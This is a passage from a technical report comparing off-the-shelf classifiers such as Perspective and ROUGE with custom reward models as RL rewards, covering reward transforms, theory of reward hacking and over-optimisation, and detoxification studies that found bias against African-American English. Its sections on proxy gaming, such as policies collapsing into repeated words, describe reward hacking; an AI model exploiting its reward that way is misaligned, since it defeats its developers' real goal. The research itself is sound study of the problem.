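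Using someone else's classifier also brings practical risks. According to the same review, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, an undocumented limit, so a policy that writes longer answers would receive no signal about the rest. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, so two training runs some months apart could have had quite different rewards. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

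### Log-odds as a reward

Developers who use a classifier as a reward must decide which form of its output to use. For their sentiment classifier, Ziegler and colleagues chose the log odds, or log[p / (1 − p)] for a probability p. The linear layer produces this number before σ is applied. It can be any real number, much like a reward model's score.

The choice can matter as much as the classifier. The table compares two responses that are equally likely under the starting model. It shows the ratio of the higher-scoring response's probability to the other's under the best policy when β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1.

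| Reward | p = 0.01 against p = 0.001 | p = 0.999 against p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Log probability, log p | 10 | 1.01 |
| Log odds, log[p / (1 − p)] | 10 | 10 |

A log-probability reward strongly penalizes clearly negative text but increases little once the classifier is nearly certain. A log-odds reward keeps increasing, so raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. At β = 0.1, the log-odds policy makes the 0.999 response about 11 billion times as probable as the 0.99 one, whereas the log-probability policy makes it only 1.09 times as probable. No reader would notice a difference in cheerfulness between the two responses, and the gap in their scores may be just a quirk of the classifier.

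Log probability also has the advantage of a Bayesian interpretation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that at β = 1 the best policy is the Bayesian posterior, with the starting model as the prior and the classifier's probability p as the likelihood. Sampling from the starting model and keeping each response with probability p would give the same result without training. If the classifier estimates the chance that a text is inoffensive, the target is the starting model's inoffensive output, in its original proportions. Log odds don't have this interpretation, and with either reward a smaller β moves the target away from the posterior.

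A custom reward model has the same problem. Its scores are also unbounded, and *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that they have no diminishing returns. To fix this, the paper applies log σ to the reward. For a classifier, this turns log odds into log probability. A single score from a reward model has no fixed meaning, so the developer first picks a reference response to each prompt and subtracts its score. The transformed reward is the log probability of beating the reference, so a response that already beats it 99% of the time has little left to gain.

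### Rankings and yes-or-no labels

Classifiers usually learn from yes-or-no labels, which discard any order within a class. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) examined whether the kind of label matters as models grow. Some tasks, such as summarization, had a range of better and worse responses, while others, such as coding, had only right and wrong ones. For each task, they trained one model to imitate the good responses and another to score good responses above bad ones.

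The scoring model did much better than imitation on the ranked tasks, and its advantage often grew with model size, but the two methods performed and scaled about equally on the yes-or-no tasks. The researchers used the same pairwise loss for both kinds of task, so the loss can't explain the difference. Learning to compare seems to help most when answers vary in quality by degree.

Askell and colleagues also tried training the scoring model on other preference data before fine-tuning it on the target task, so that they could get more out of each human comparison during fine-tuning. This extra stage worked better when they converted its data into good-or-bad judgements than when they left it as rankings.

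These results support collecting rankings for qualities that come in degrees, but they are only indirect evidence against an off-the-shelf classifier, because the baseline was imitation and the researchers trained every scorer themselves. A custom scorer can also learn from yes-or-no labels. For example, Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect and estimate the chance that a new solution is right. These models are classifiers, but developers train them for the task at hand, and for a mathematics problem "correct" is close to what the designers want.

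### Classification algorithms trained on preferences

Sun and colleagues ask whether a reward model needs the Bradley–Terry formula. In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score doesn't change which response is selected. They therefore propose order consistency as the goal, which means that the reward model should give the higher score to whichever of two responses is truly better. Because human labels are noisy, in practice the model is trained to match the order in the labels as often as possible.

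The Bradley–Terry loss is one way to turn comparisons into a reward model. An alternative is to split up each pair, label the preferred response 1 and the rejected response 0, and train an ordinary classifier on the individual responses. The classifier isn't given the pairings, so it learns to estimate how likely a response is to be preferred on average over the responses it could be paired with. The log odds of that probability serve as the reward.

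Sun and colleagues call the method compatible with "off-the-shelf binary classifiers", by which they mean training algorithms. One they use is LightGBM, a widely used program for building decision trees, which can't score the quality of text until a developer trains it on preference data. In this report's terms, the result is a custom reward model with a different loss, so its success isn't evidence that a finished toxicity or sentiment classifier would work as a reward for a policy.

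The experiments covered more than 12,000 setups, using six language models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, separate prompt sets for helpfulness and harmlessness, and different amounts and qualities of labels. They compared three reward models: a small neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, a similar network trained as a classifier, and LightGBM. Existing "golden" reward models stood in for people, both supplying the labels, with errors added on purpose, and scoring the final results. For each test prompt, the reward model under test picked the response it scored highest out of 500.

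The classification methods generally did better across the range tested, from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but its performance fell more as errors increased. Human data probably has a higher error rate than that. If every pair had one right answer and labellers made independent mistakes, the 72% agreement in the Reddit project would imply that each labeller was wrong about 17% of the time. The classification methods' advantage is more striking because the simulated errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which should have favoured the method built on it. However, the test used no human labellers, and real disagreements are less regular than the simulated errors.

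The researchers also had the golden models compare responses to different prompts, which trained better reward models than the usual comparisons within a prompt. The benefit was largest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality, as randomly sampled pairs often are. Comparisons across prompts can help determine the arbitrary constants c(x). It is less clear that people could make these comparisons well, since a labeller would have to decide, for example, whether a poem answers its prompt better than a tax explanation answers a different one.

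Order consistency is enough for best-of-N, which Sun and colleagues used to test their reward models, but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. Probability, log probability and log odds rank responses identically, but using them as rewards leads to very different policies. The experiments therefore don't show whether the classifiers' advantage would carry over to PPO.

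## What theory says about which proxy survives optimisation

The argument that a custom reward model is more robust has four premises: people labelled its training data for the actual goal, that data resembles the policy's own output, its input includes the prompt as well as the response, and developers can retrain it when optimisation exposes a flaw. An off-the-shelf classifier usually has none of these advantages, but a classifier retrained for the task could have all of them.

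### Testing the premises

Ziegler and colleagues' labellers judged happiness in stories, while their sentiment classifier learned from product reviews. The reward model's advantage here comes from the question the labellers answered. If the same people had marked single continuations as happy or not happy, a classifier could have learned the same goal. Label format also made little difference to RewardBench scores in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which reports 92.7 for a reward model trained on ratings and 93.0 for one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

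How well a reward model guides a policy depends partly on how closely its training data match that policy's outputs. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for one small policy, using another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgments. A reward model trained only on the policy's own outputs correctly ranked 66.0% of pairs from that policy, while one trained only on responses from a public dataset ranked 58.7% correctly. On pairs from the public dataset, the first model scored 63.0% and the second 76.2%. A published reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark and still be a worse guide to a particular policy than one trained on that policy's outputs. But the advantage of custom data fades as training moves the policy away from that data, a drift that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes.

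Seeing the prompt helps a scoring model because "I can't help with that" is always inoffensive but is a good answer only to some requests. A developer can give a classifier the prompt too, but a model that receives it may not make much use of it. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on prompts that call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation for teenagers. Three published reward models from the Skywork family averaged only 65–70% on this test.

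The clearest case for retraining is an Atari experiment that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reproduces. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed. New feedback would have let people correct the flaw, but a team that collects comparisons only once also has a frozen reward model. A team can retrain a classifier too if it has the weights, but not if it can only use the classifier through someone else's service. The paper calls reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", because nobody knows whether improvements to the reward model can keep up with the gaming in practice.

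Together, the premises support collecting new labels for the task, whatever their format, but they don't show that the resulting scorer is safe to optimise.

### What the best policy does with one bad score

Written out in full, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the penalised reward shows that any policy π earns an average of β log Z minus β times its KL divergence from π*. The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do better. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived similar results in the 2000s and language-model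 researchers largely rediscovered them.

Suppose the story policy has three possible continuations. A plain one has a starting probability of 0.90, and its proxy reward and true value are both 1. A warm one has a starting probability of 0.099, and its proxy reward and true value are both 2. The third just repeats the word "wonderful". It has a starting probability of 0.001 and a true value of 0, but the scorer gives it a proxy reward of 6.

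| Policy | Plain | Warm | Repetitive | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| β = 2 | 83.7% | 15.2% | 1.1% | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| β = 1 | 68.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 5.69 | 0.10 |

Weak optimisation helps slightly, and strong optimisation ruins the policy while the proxy reward keeps rising. An ordinary accuracy test would barely have revealed this problem. The scorer correctly ranks about 99% of pairs of different continuations sampled from the starting model, because the repetitive continuation hardly ever appears. A fixed KL target might not help either, because a policy that always wrote the repetitive continuation would be only 6.9 nats from the starting model, within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

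The example also shows why on-policy data is useful. Labellers would see the repetitive continuation in about one in 1,000 samples from the starting model, but in about one in nine from the policy at β = 1. They could then rate it lower before the policy collapsed.

The smaller the scoring error, the lower β must be before the bad output overtakes the best one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example in which a bad output starts at 2% probability and scores only 0.02 points above the best one. β has to fall below about 0.006 before the bad output becomes the more common of the two. Real training also stops short of the exact optimum, and PPO can't reinforce a response that the policy never samples, so a short run may not move the policy as far as the formula implies.

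### Proxies that can be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe no matter how hard one optimises it. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy score but a lower true score than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is hackable only if the robot can act at random. Without randomness, no set of rooms has a higher proxy score and a lower true score than another set. With randomness, a robot could clean all three rooms 45% of the time and otherwise nothing, which averages 0.9 on the proxy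 and has a true score of 1.35. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 on both, so its proxy score is higher and its true score is lower.

Language models sample their responses, so they face the same problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies includes all the small variations on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy in the set exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score, which makes it useless. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of probabilities, so each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the proxy's direction matches the true reward's, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This remains true when the set is restricted to policies that already score well on the proxy.

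The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It doesn't cover choosing from a finite list of policies, as when a developer picks one of five finished models. For any such list of policies that behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy exists, although the developer may have a different one.

Neither a reward model nor a classifier is likely to meet this standard, so a developer can't use the theorem to choose between them. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never find the harmful change.

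### Safety near the starting model

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a less strict standard. They require only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated on the starting model's outputs, and they count it as reward hacking when optimisation leaves the policy worse than the starting model. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, their main theorem amounts to this:

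(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/c) · [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − c²) · χ²) ]

Here c is the correlation, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the starting model. The χ² divergence is the average of π/ρ over the new policy's responses, minus 1. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the new policy gives high probability to responses that were rare under the starting model.

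In the three-continuation example, the correlation is 0.83. At β = 2, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.037, and the actual gain is 0.042. At β = 1, the bound drops just below zero, so it no longer guarantees any improvement, and the true value falls slightly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a tighter bound of the same kind.

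This result gives some theoretical support to the claim about custom reward models. If training on the policy's own outputs raises the correlation, the policy can move further before the guarantee runs out. The benefit may be modest, because raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.8 reduces √(1 − c²), the weight on the divergence, from 0.92 to 0.60. Developers also can't directly measure a reward model's correlation with the true reward, only its correlation with labels. The theorem also doesn't establish that a policy with a positive bound exists.

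Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between their scores is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

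### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty works only if the policy incurs a large penalty for reaching the scorer's worst mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this depends on how common extreme errors are. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

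Suppose the chance that a response from the starting model scores above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A policy can add at least 1 to its average reward by producing responses that score above 100 in 1% of cases, which requires a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.08 nats. Producing responses that score above 1,000 in 0.1% of cases gives the same gain with about 0.013 nats, so the gain requires less divergence as the responses become more extreme. If the chance is e^−t instead, which is light-tailed, both versions require a little under 1 nat.

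Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If true quality is light-tailed, those policies are no better than the starting model. This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality, but it doesn't show that PPO would find such policies.

The researchers also prove that if quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β enough can make the best policy's true quality arbitrarily high. This result can fail without independence, even if errors average zero at every level of quality. In the researchers' example, errors occur only among middling responses, so selecting for very high scores selects middling responses whose errors raised their scores, and the benefit of optimisation disappears. *Take Goodhart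 Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the error's tail is heavy enough relative to the goal's that more optimisation makes the true outcome worse.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores looked light-tailed on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model but were ambiguous on random tokens. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found no way to gain much reward with little KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. They don't explain why Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that case depend on the quality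 of the response.

A bounded reward, such as a classifier's probability, cannot have heavy tails, which gives a classifier used this way an advantage over an ordinary reward model. But the classifier can still give top scores to the wrong responses, and a small enough β would let the policy exploit those errors.

### Accurate scores that barely vary

A scorer can also fail because the policy learns too slowly from it. If the policy's likely responses all score close to their average, each update has little effect. Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores across the policy's own responses the reward variance. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

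Training can be slow even with an accurate reward model, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A model that scored the plain, warm and repetitive continuations at 1.00, 1.01 and 0.99 would rank them perfectly, but the policy would learn very slowly because the scores are so close. For policies that can adjust each response's probability separately, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can raise true reward quickly. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy.

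These proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. So the researchers also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, treating ArmoRM's score as the true reward. They built a perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. With all the reward models on a common scale, its scores had a variance of 0.111, against 0.630 for the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own outputs. That second model ranked only 66% of pairs from the policy correctly, yet it raised the true reward much faster. Early in training, it also beat training on ArmoRM itself.

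Across the six reward models in this experiment, variance correlated with true gain after one pass through the prompts at 0.83. Accuracy on the policy's outputs correlated with it at −0.28, although the deliberately squeezed model lowers that figure. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94.

A proxy that speeds up learning may not survive long optimisation. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate models typically reached a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy. In best-of-N, which involves no gradual learning, a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal.

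Results for a custom reward model are encouraging, with reward variance doubling from 0.314 to 0.630 as the share of training prompts with on-policy pairs rose from none to all. An off-the-shelf toxicity classifier could leave an already polite policy with little to learn from, because nearly all of its responses would score close to 1 on "1 minus toxicity". Using log odds would spread the scores out, but some of the added spread may be noise.

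### When one score can't represent everyone

All of this assumes a single true reward, which may not exist when several people give comparisons, even if each person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can fit.

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, an earlier version of their work on order consistency, give one set of assumptions that leads to the model: each response has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. These assumptions don't hold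 when groups of annotators have different needs.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model trained on human comparisons ranks responses by their average chance of being preferred to the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

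A reward model can score one response above another that most people prefer. Suppose three people rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and all of them against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most people prefer A. If C is removed from the data, A scores higher. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to follow the majority among the known faults that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. B may be the better compromise in this case, but nobody deliberately chose the rule that favours it.

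Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot can mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose the information is a minor nuisance to the 80% of users who are well off, worth −1 point to each, and worth 10 points to each of the rest. Mentioning the grants is worth 1.2 points per user on average, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving them out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Ratings could recover it if everyone used the scale in the same way, which Ziegler and colleagues' labellers did not. Comparisons are the weaker format here, although they do rank responses correctly when the individual differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every response.

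One proposal is to drop the single score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes this as a game between two policies. In the three-person cycle, the solution is to give A, B and C equally often, which wins half the time against any opponent. But this method wouldn't help the low-income students, because leaving out the grants wins 80% of comparisons, so the game's solution always leaves them out. The preference model is learned from limited data, so a policy could exploit its errors too.

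Siththaranjan and colleagues still score responses, but their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each one instead of a single value. A wide range signals that people disagree or judged by conflicting criteria. They tested this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13.4%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. They did not train a policy against these reward models.

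Another option is to have labellers rank more responses at a time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal the mix of preferences among annotators of different types, and that identifying this mix requires rankings of at least three responses. OpenAI's labellers met that condition for InstructGPT by ranking four to nine responses, whereas HelpSteer3's compared only two.

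## Experiments that optimise an existing scorer and then ask people

Experiments are needed to measure how much a developer loses by optimising a scorer built for something else. The most direct test would be to train one policy on that scorer and another on a reward model trained on human comparisons, keep everything else the same, and have people compare the outputs. The story task that Ziegler and colleagues ran in 2019 comes close to this.

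### Happy stories and product reviews

For each test excerpt, two policies wrote two continuations each. Three labellers picked the best of the four, and the majority decided which policy won. A policy trained on 5,000 human choices beat the starting model on 88% of 1,024 excerpts and the policy trained on the Amazon review classifier on 77%. Sampling error is only about three percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap between the two trained policies. The cause of the gap is less clear, because the scorers differed in more than the format of their labels.

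The classifier was trained on product reviews instead of stories, and it was much smaller, with six layers against the reward model's 36. The labellers also had a rule that the classifier lacked: to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative even if its attitude was positive. If the judges followed the same rule, the policy trained with the classifier could write the happier continuation and still lose, and the 77% would include those losses. A fairer comparison would have used a classifier of the same size trained on yes-or-no labels from the same people.

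The judges came from the same labelling service as the people who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because a policy can win by exploiting the labellers' quirks. The danger is clear in their summarisation results, where labellers preferred one policy's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts, although that policy mostly copied whole sentences. They liked a program that copied the first three sentences even more. The danger seems smaller for stories, where labellers agreed with the researchers at least as often as they agreed with each other.

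The experiment also included few training runs. The paper omits error bars from its plots of human evaluations because the researchers had no estimate of how much results vary between runs, which they considered the largest source of uncertainty. Policies trained on 20,000 human choices, or on 5,000 collected online, did about as well as the winning policy, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain its win. But the classifier's policy could have come from an unlucky run. In the vivid-description task, a policy trained on 2,500 choices did badly, and the researchers blamed randomness in reinforcement learning.

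The 77% result is good evidence that a scorer built for the task can beat a small one trained for another domain, but only weak evidence that training on human comparisons works better than training on class labels.

### Recovering a reward that is already known

A simulation in the same paper helps separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the target. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labels with simulated ones that always favoured the continuation with the highest score from the review classifier. They trained a reward model on these labels and a policy on the reward model, then compared that policy with one trained directly on the classifier. Both policies were 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, held at about 8 nats from the starting model, and they ran each setting with five random seeds.

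Training on a reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices raised the classifier's score nearly as much as training directly on the classifier. Early in training, the score sometimes rose faster with the reward model, which fits the theoretical result that a language model can learn faster from an imperfect reward model.

Learning from comparisons therefore has no lasting advantage when a program can already compute the target, because at best it recovers that target after tens of thousands of judgements. Even this result overstates how well reward models do with human labels, since the simulated human never made a mistake, whereas real labellers often disagreed.

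The simulation needed at least 20,000 choices, but 5,000 real ones were enough. The simulation measured how much the policy could raise a numerical score, while the judges only had to notice which story was happier, so they may not have seen the difference that further training made.

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the review classifier over-optimised it, producing text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The penalty was therefore a large part of what made the classifier usable as a training signal.

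### Word overlap against learned rewards

Summarisation has a longer history of off-the-shelf rewards. The usual one was ROUGE, a family of formulas that count how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE isn't a classifier, so we can infer little from its failures about how a good classifier would do. But they show what can happen when developers optimise a convenient measure that is only loosely related to quality.

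In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one summary written by a person and four by different systems, and five crowdworkers had rated each summary. The researchers turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons and used the Bradley–Terry loss, which did a little better than predicting the ratings directly.

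They then measured how well different scorers matched the ratings. The table gives each scorer's rank correlation with people's ratings and, of the summaries it identified as good, the share that people also rated as good. A good summary had to average at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and be among the best two of the five.

| Scorer | Rank correlation | Correctly identified as good |
|---|---|---|
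| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 39% |
| Similarity to the reference, using BERT | 0.31 | 44% |
| Trained on ratings, with hand-designed features | 0.18 | 27% |
| Trained on ratings, without a pretrained language model | 0.32 | 48% |
| Trained on ratings, using BERT | 0.51 | 56% |

A scorer trained on human ratings with hand-designed features did worse than the ROUGE formula. Most of the improvement appeared only when the ratings were combined with BERT, a pretrained language model that turns text into numerical representations. Even the best scorer was wrong about 44% of the summaries it picked out.

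Böhm and colleagues used this scorer as the reward to train an existing summariser that selects sentences from an article and then rephrases them. The original version used ROUGE as its reward. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. Summaries from the version trained on the learned reward averaged 2.20, against 1.75 for the ROUGE version, and were rated higher for 75% of the articles and lower for 15%. The ROUGE version scored higher on ROUGE.

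This is a cleaner comparison than the sentiment one because both rewards trained the same system, but it is small. Six of the summaries trained with ROUGE contained redundant sentences, compared with two under the learned reward, so a rule against repetition might have closed some of the gap. The learned reward itself had some help from a rule, because the researchers stopped the summariser from adding sentences once a summary reached 1.2 times the length of the reference, to match the typical length of the original system's summaries.

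Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with reward models using best-of-N sampling, without training a policy. For each Reddit post, they took the summary each scorer rated highest out of up to 2,048, and asked labellers to compare it with the human-written reference. Best of 2,048 is about 6.6 nats from the starting model, less than the distance in the story task.

Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when the researchers optimised ROUGE than when they optimised any of the three reward models. One of the reward models was an earlier version trained on about three-quarters as much data. The reward models could also fail under heavy optimisation, but quality improved more before they did.

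Unlike a reward model, ROUGE can't reward a summary for being better than the reference, because an exact copy of the reference already gets the highest possible score. But labellers on this project preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback over the references 61% of the time.

### Agreement as the policy improves

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often each scorer agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries from the same model was better. ROUGE agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models and 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a policy trained with human feedback. The other agreement figures fell as well, so the drop may not mean that ROUGE in particular becomes less reliable as the policy improves.

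| Source of both summaries | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Choosing the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B policy trained on human feedback | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |

Between the top and bottom rows, agreement fell by about eight percentage points for ROUGE, the reward model and the labellers alike, probably because the summaries had become harder to tell apart. ROUGE had started only eight points above chance, so this fall reduced it to chance, while the reward model was still useful. The difference comes from ROUGE's lower starting point and is not evidence that ROUGE decays faster than a reward model. The match between the declines is uncertain, because the estimate for two labellers in the bottom row has a standard error of almost six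 points.

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was trained only on Reddit summaries, but it also agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, almost the same as the 66.9% agreement between labellers. This suggests that a scorer can still work when only the domain changes, although Reddit posts and news articles are closer to each other than product reviews are to fiction, and the task stayed the same.

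### Toxicity scores after detoxification

Toxicity classifiers come closer to the choice developers face. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman described how Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective API to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. Both uses select text by its score, though without reinforcement learning.

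Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested what people thought of the results. The DeepMind researchers used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and three ways of making it less toxic:

- They removed documents with high Perspective scores before training. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.
- They sampled up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed.
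- They used PPLM, a method that adjusts the model's internal state as it writes, to steer it towards text that a small classifier predicts will be harmless.

For non-toxic prompts, the original model had a 44% chance of producing at least one continuation in 25 that scored above 0.5 on Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. The three methods together reduced that chance to 1%.

At least three annotators then rated each of 300 continuations from every version of the model. Because high-scoring continuations were rare, the researchers included extra ones and weighted the results to correct for this. Human-rated toxicity fell, and methods that lowered the average Perspective score generally lowered the average human rating too, so the classifier was a useful guide for modest reductions.

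Individual high Perspective scores became much less reliable after strong intervention. Annotators judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless, and identity terms were a common cause of these false positives. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

This can happen even if the classifier stays the same, because as a model writes less toxic text, the classifier's mistakes make up a larger share of what it still flags. For the same reason, a score of 0.7 is weaker evidence of toxicity in a collection where toxic text is rare. A developer who kept pushing the score down would increasingly be training the model not to mention gay people. Welbl and colleagues doubted that further reductions in the score would make the output less toxic to human readers. The outputs that still score high are the most useful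 ones for people to label, because if the team can retrain the scorer, the new labels could correct its most common mistakes.

### What detoxified models stopped writing well

Welbl and colleagues also measured the loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. The strictest training filter raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.37 to 2.66, slightly above that of an unfiltered model less than a third of the size. The original model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, but filtering harmed its predictions of text about female actors more. Filtering also harmed predictions of tweets in African-American English, which the original model already predicted less well, more than predictions of tweets in White-aligned English.

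Some of the overall damage may come from throwing away 78% of the training data, which reinforcement learning against a classifier wouldn't do. But a filter applied to the output can be seriously biased against a group and still raise the loss only slightly, so a small rise is weak evidence that the filter treats groups equally. The researchers prove that if every text of n tokens keeps at least a probability ε of passing the filter, the loss per token can't rise by more than −(log ε)/n. If a filter rejected 99% of 100-token texts that mention a particular group, those texts would almost disappear, but the loss on them would rise by at most 0.046 per token.

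Perspective's scores also differed from the annotators' ratings when prompts were grouped by dialect. After the strictest training filter, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would get a high Perspective score was 22% for prompts in African-American English and 14% for prompts in White-aligned English. Annotators found similar, low toxicity in the continuations for both, though with only 100 samples in each group they could have missed a small difference.

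Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar harm when they applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, including PPLM and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. They took the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-aligned English, and had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations with GPT-2's. Every method reduced toxicity but usually lowered quality too, and quality fell more for African-American English. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when given African-American English prompts. Crowdworkers preferred the continuations from GeDi, which steers GPT-2 with a second language model, for staying on topic only half as often with these prompts as with White-aligned ones.

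Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest settings, the ratio reached almost 400. Because the gap grew steadily with the strength of detoxification, it is unlikely to be a quirk of the sample.

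The two papers report different results on general text quality. Annotators in the DeepMind study found little difference between the original and detoxified models in grammar, comprehensibility or consistency with the prompt, with no gap larger than four percentage points. The models, prompts and methods differed, so each result could be right in its own setting.

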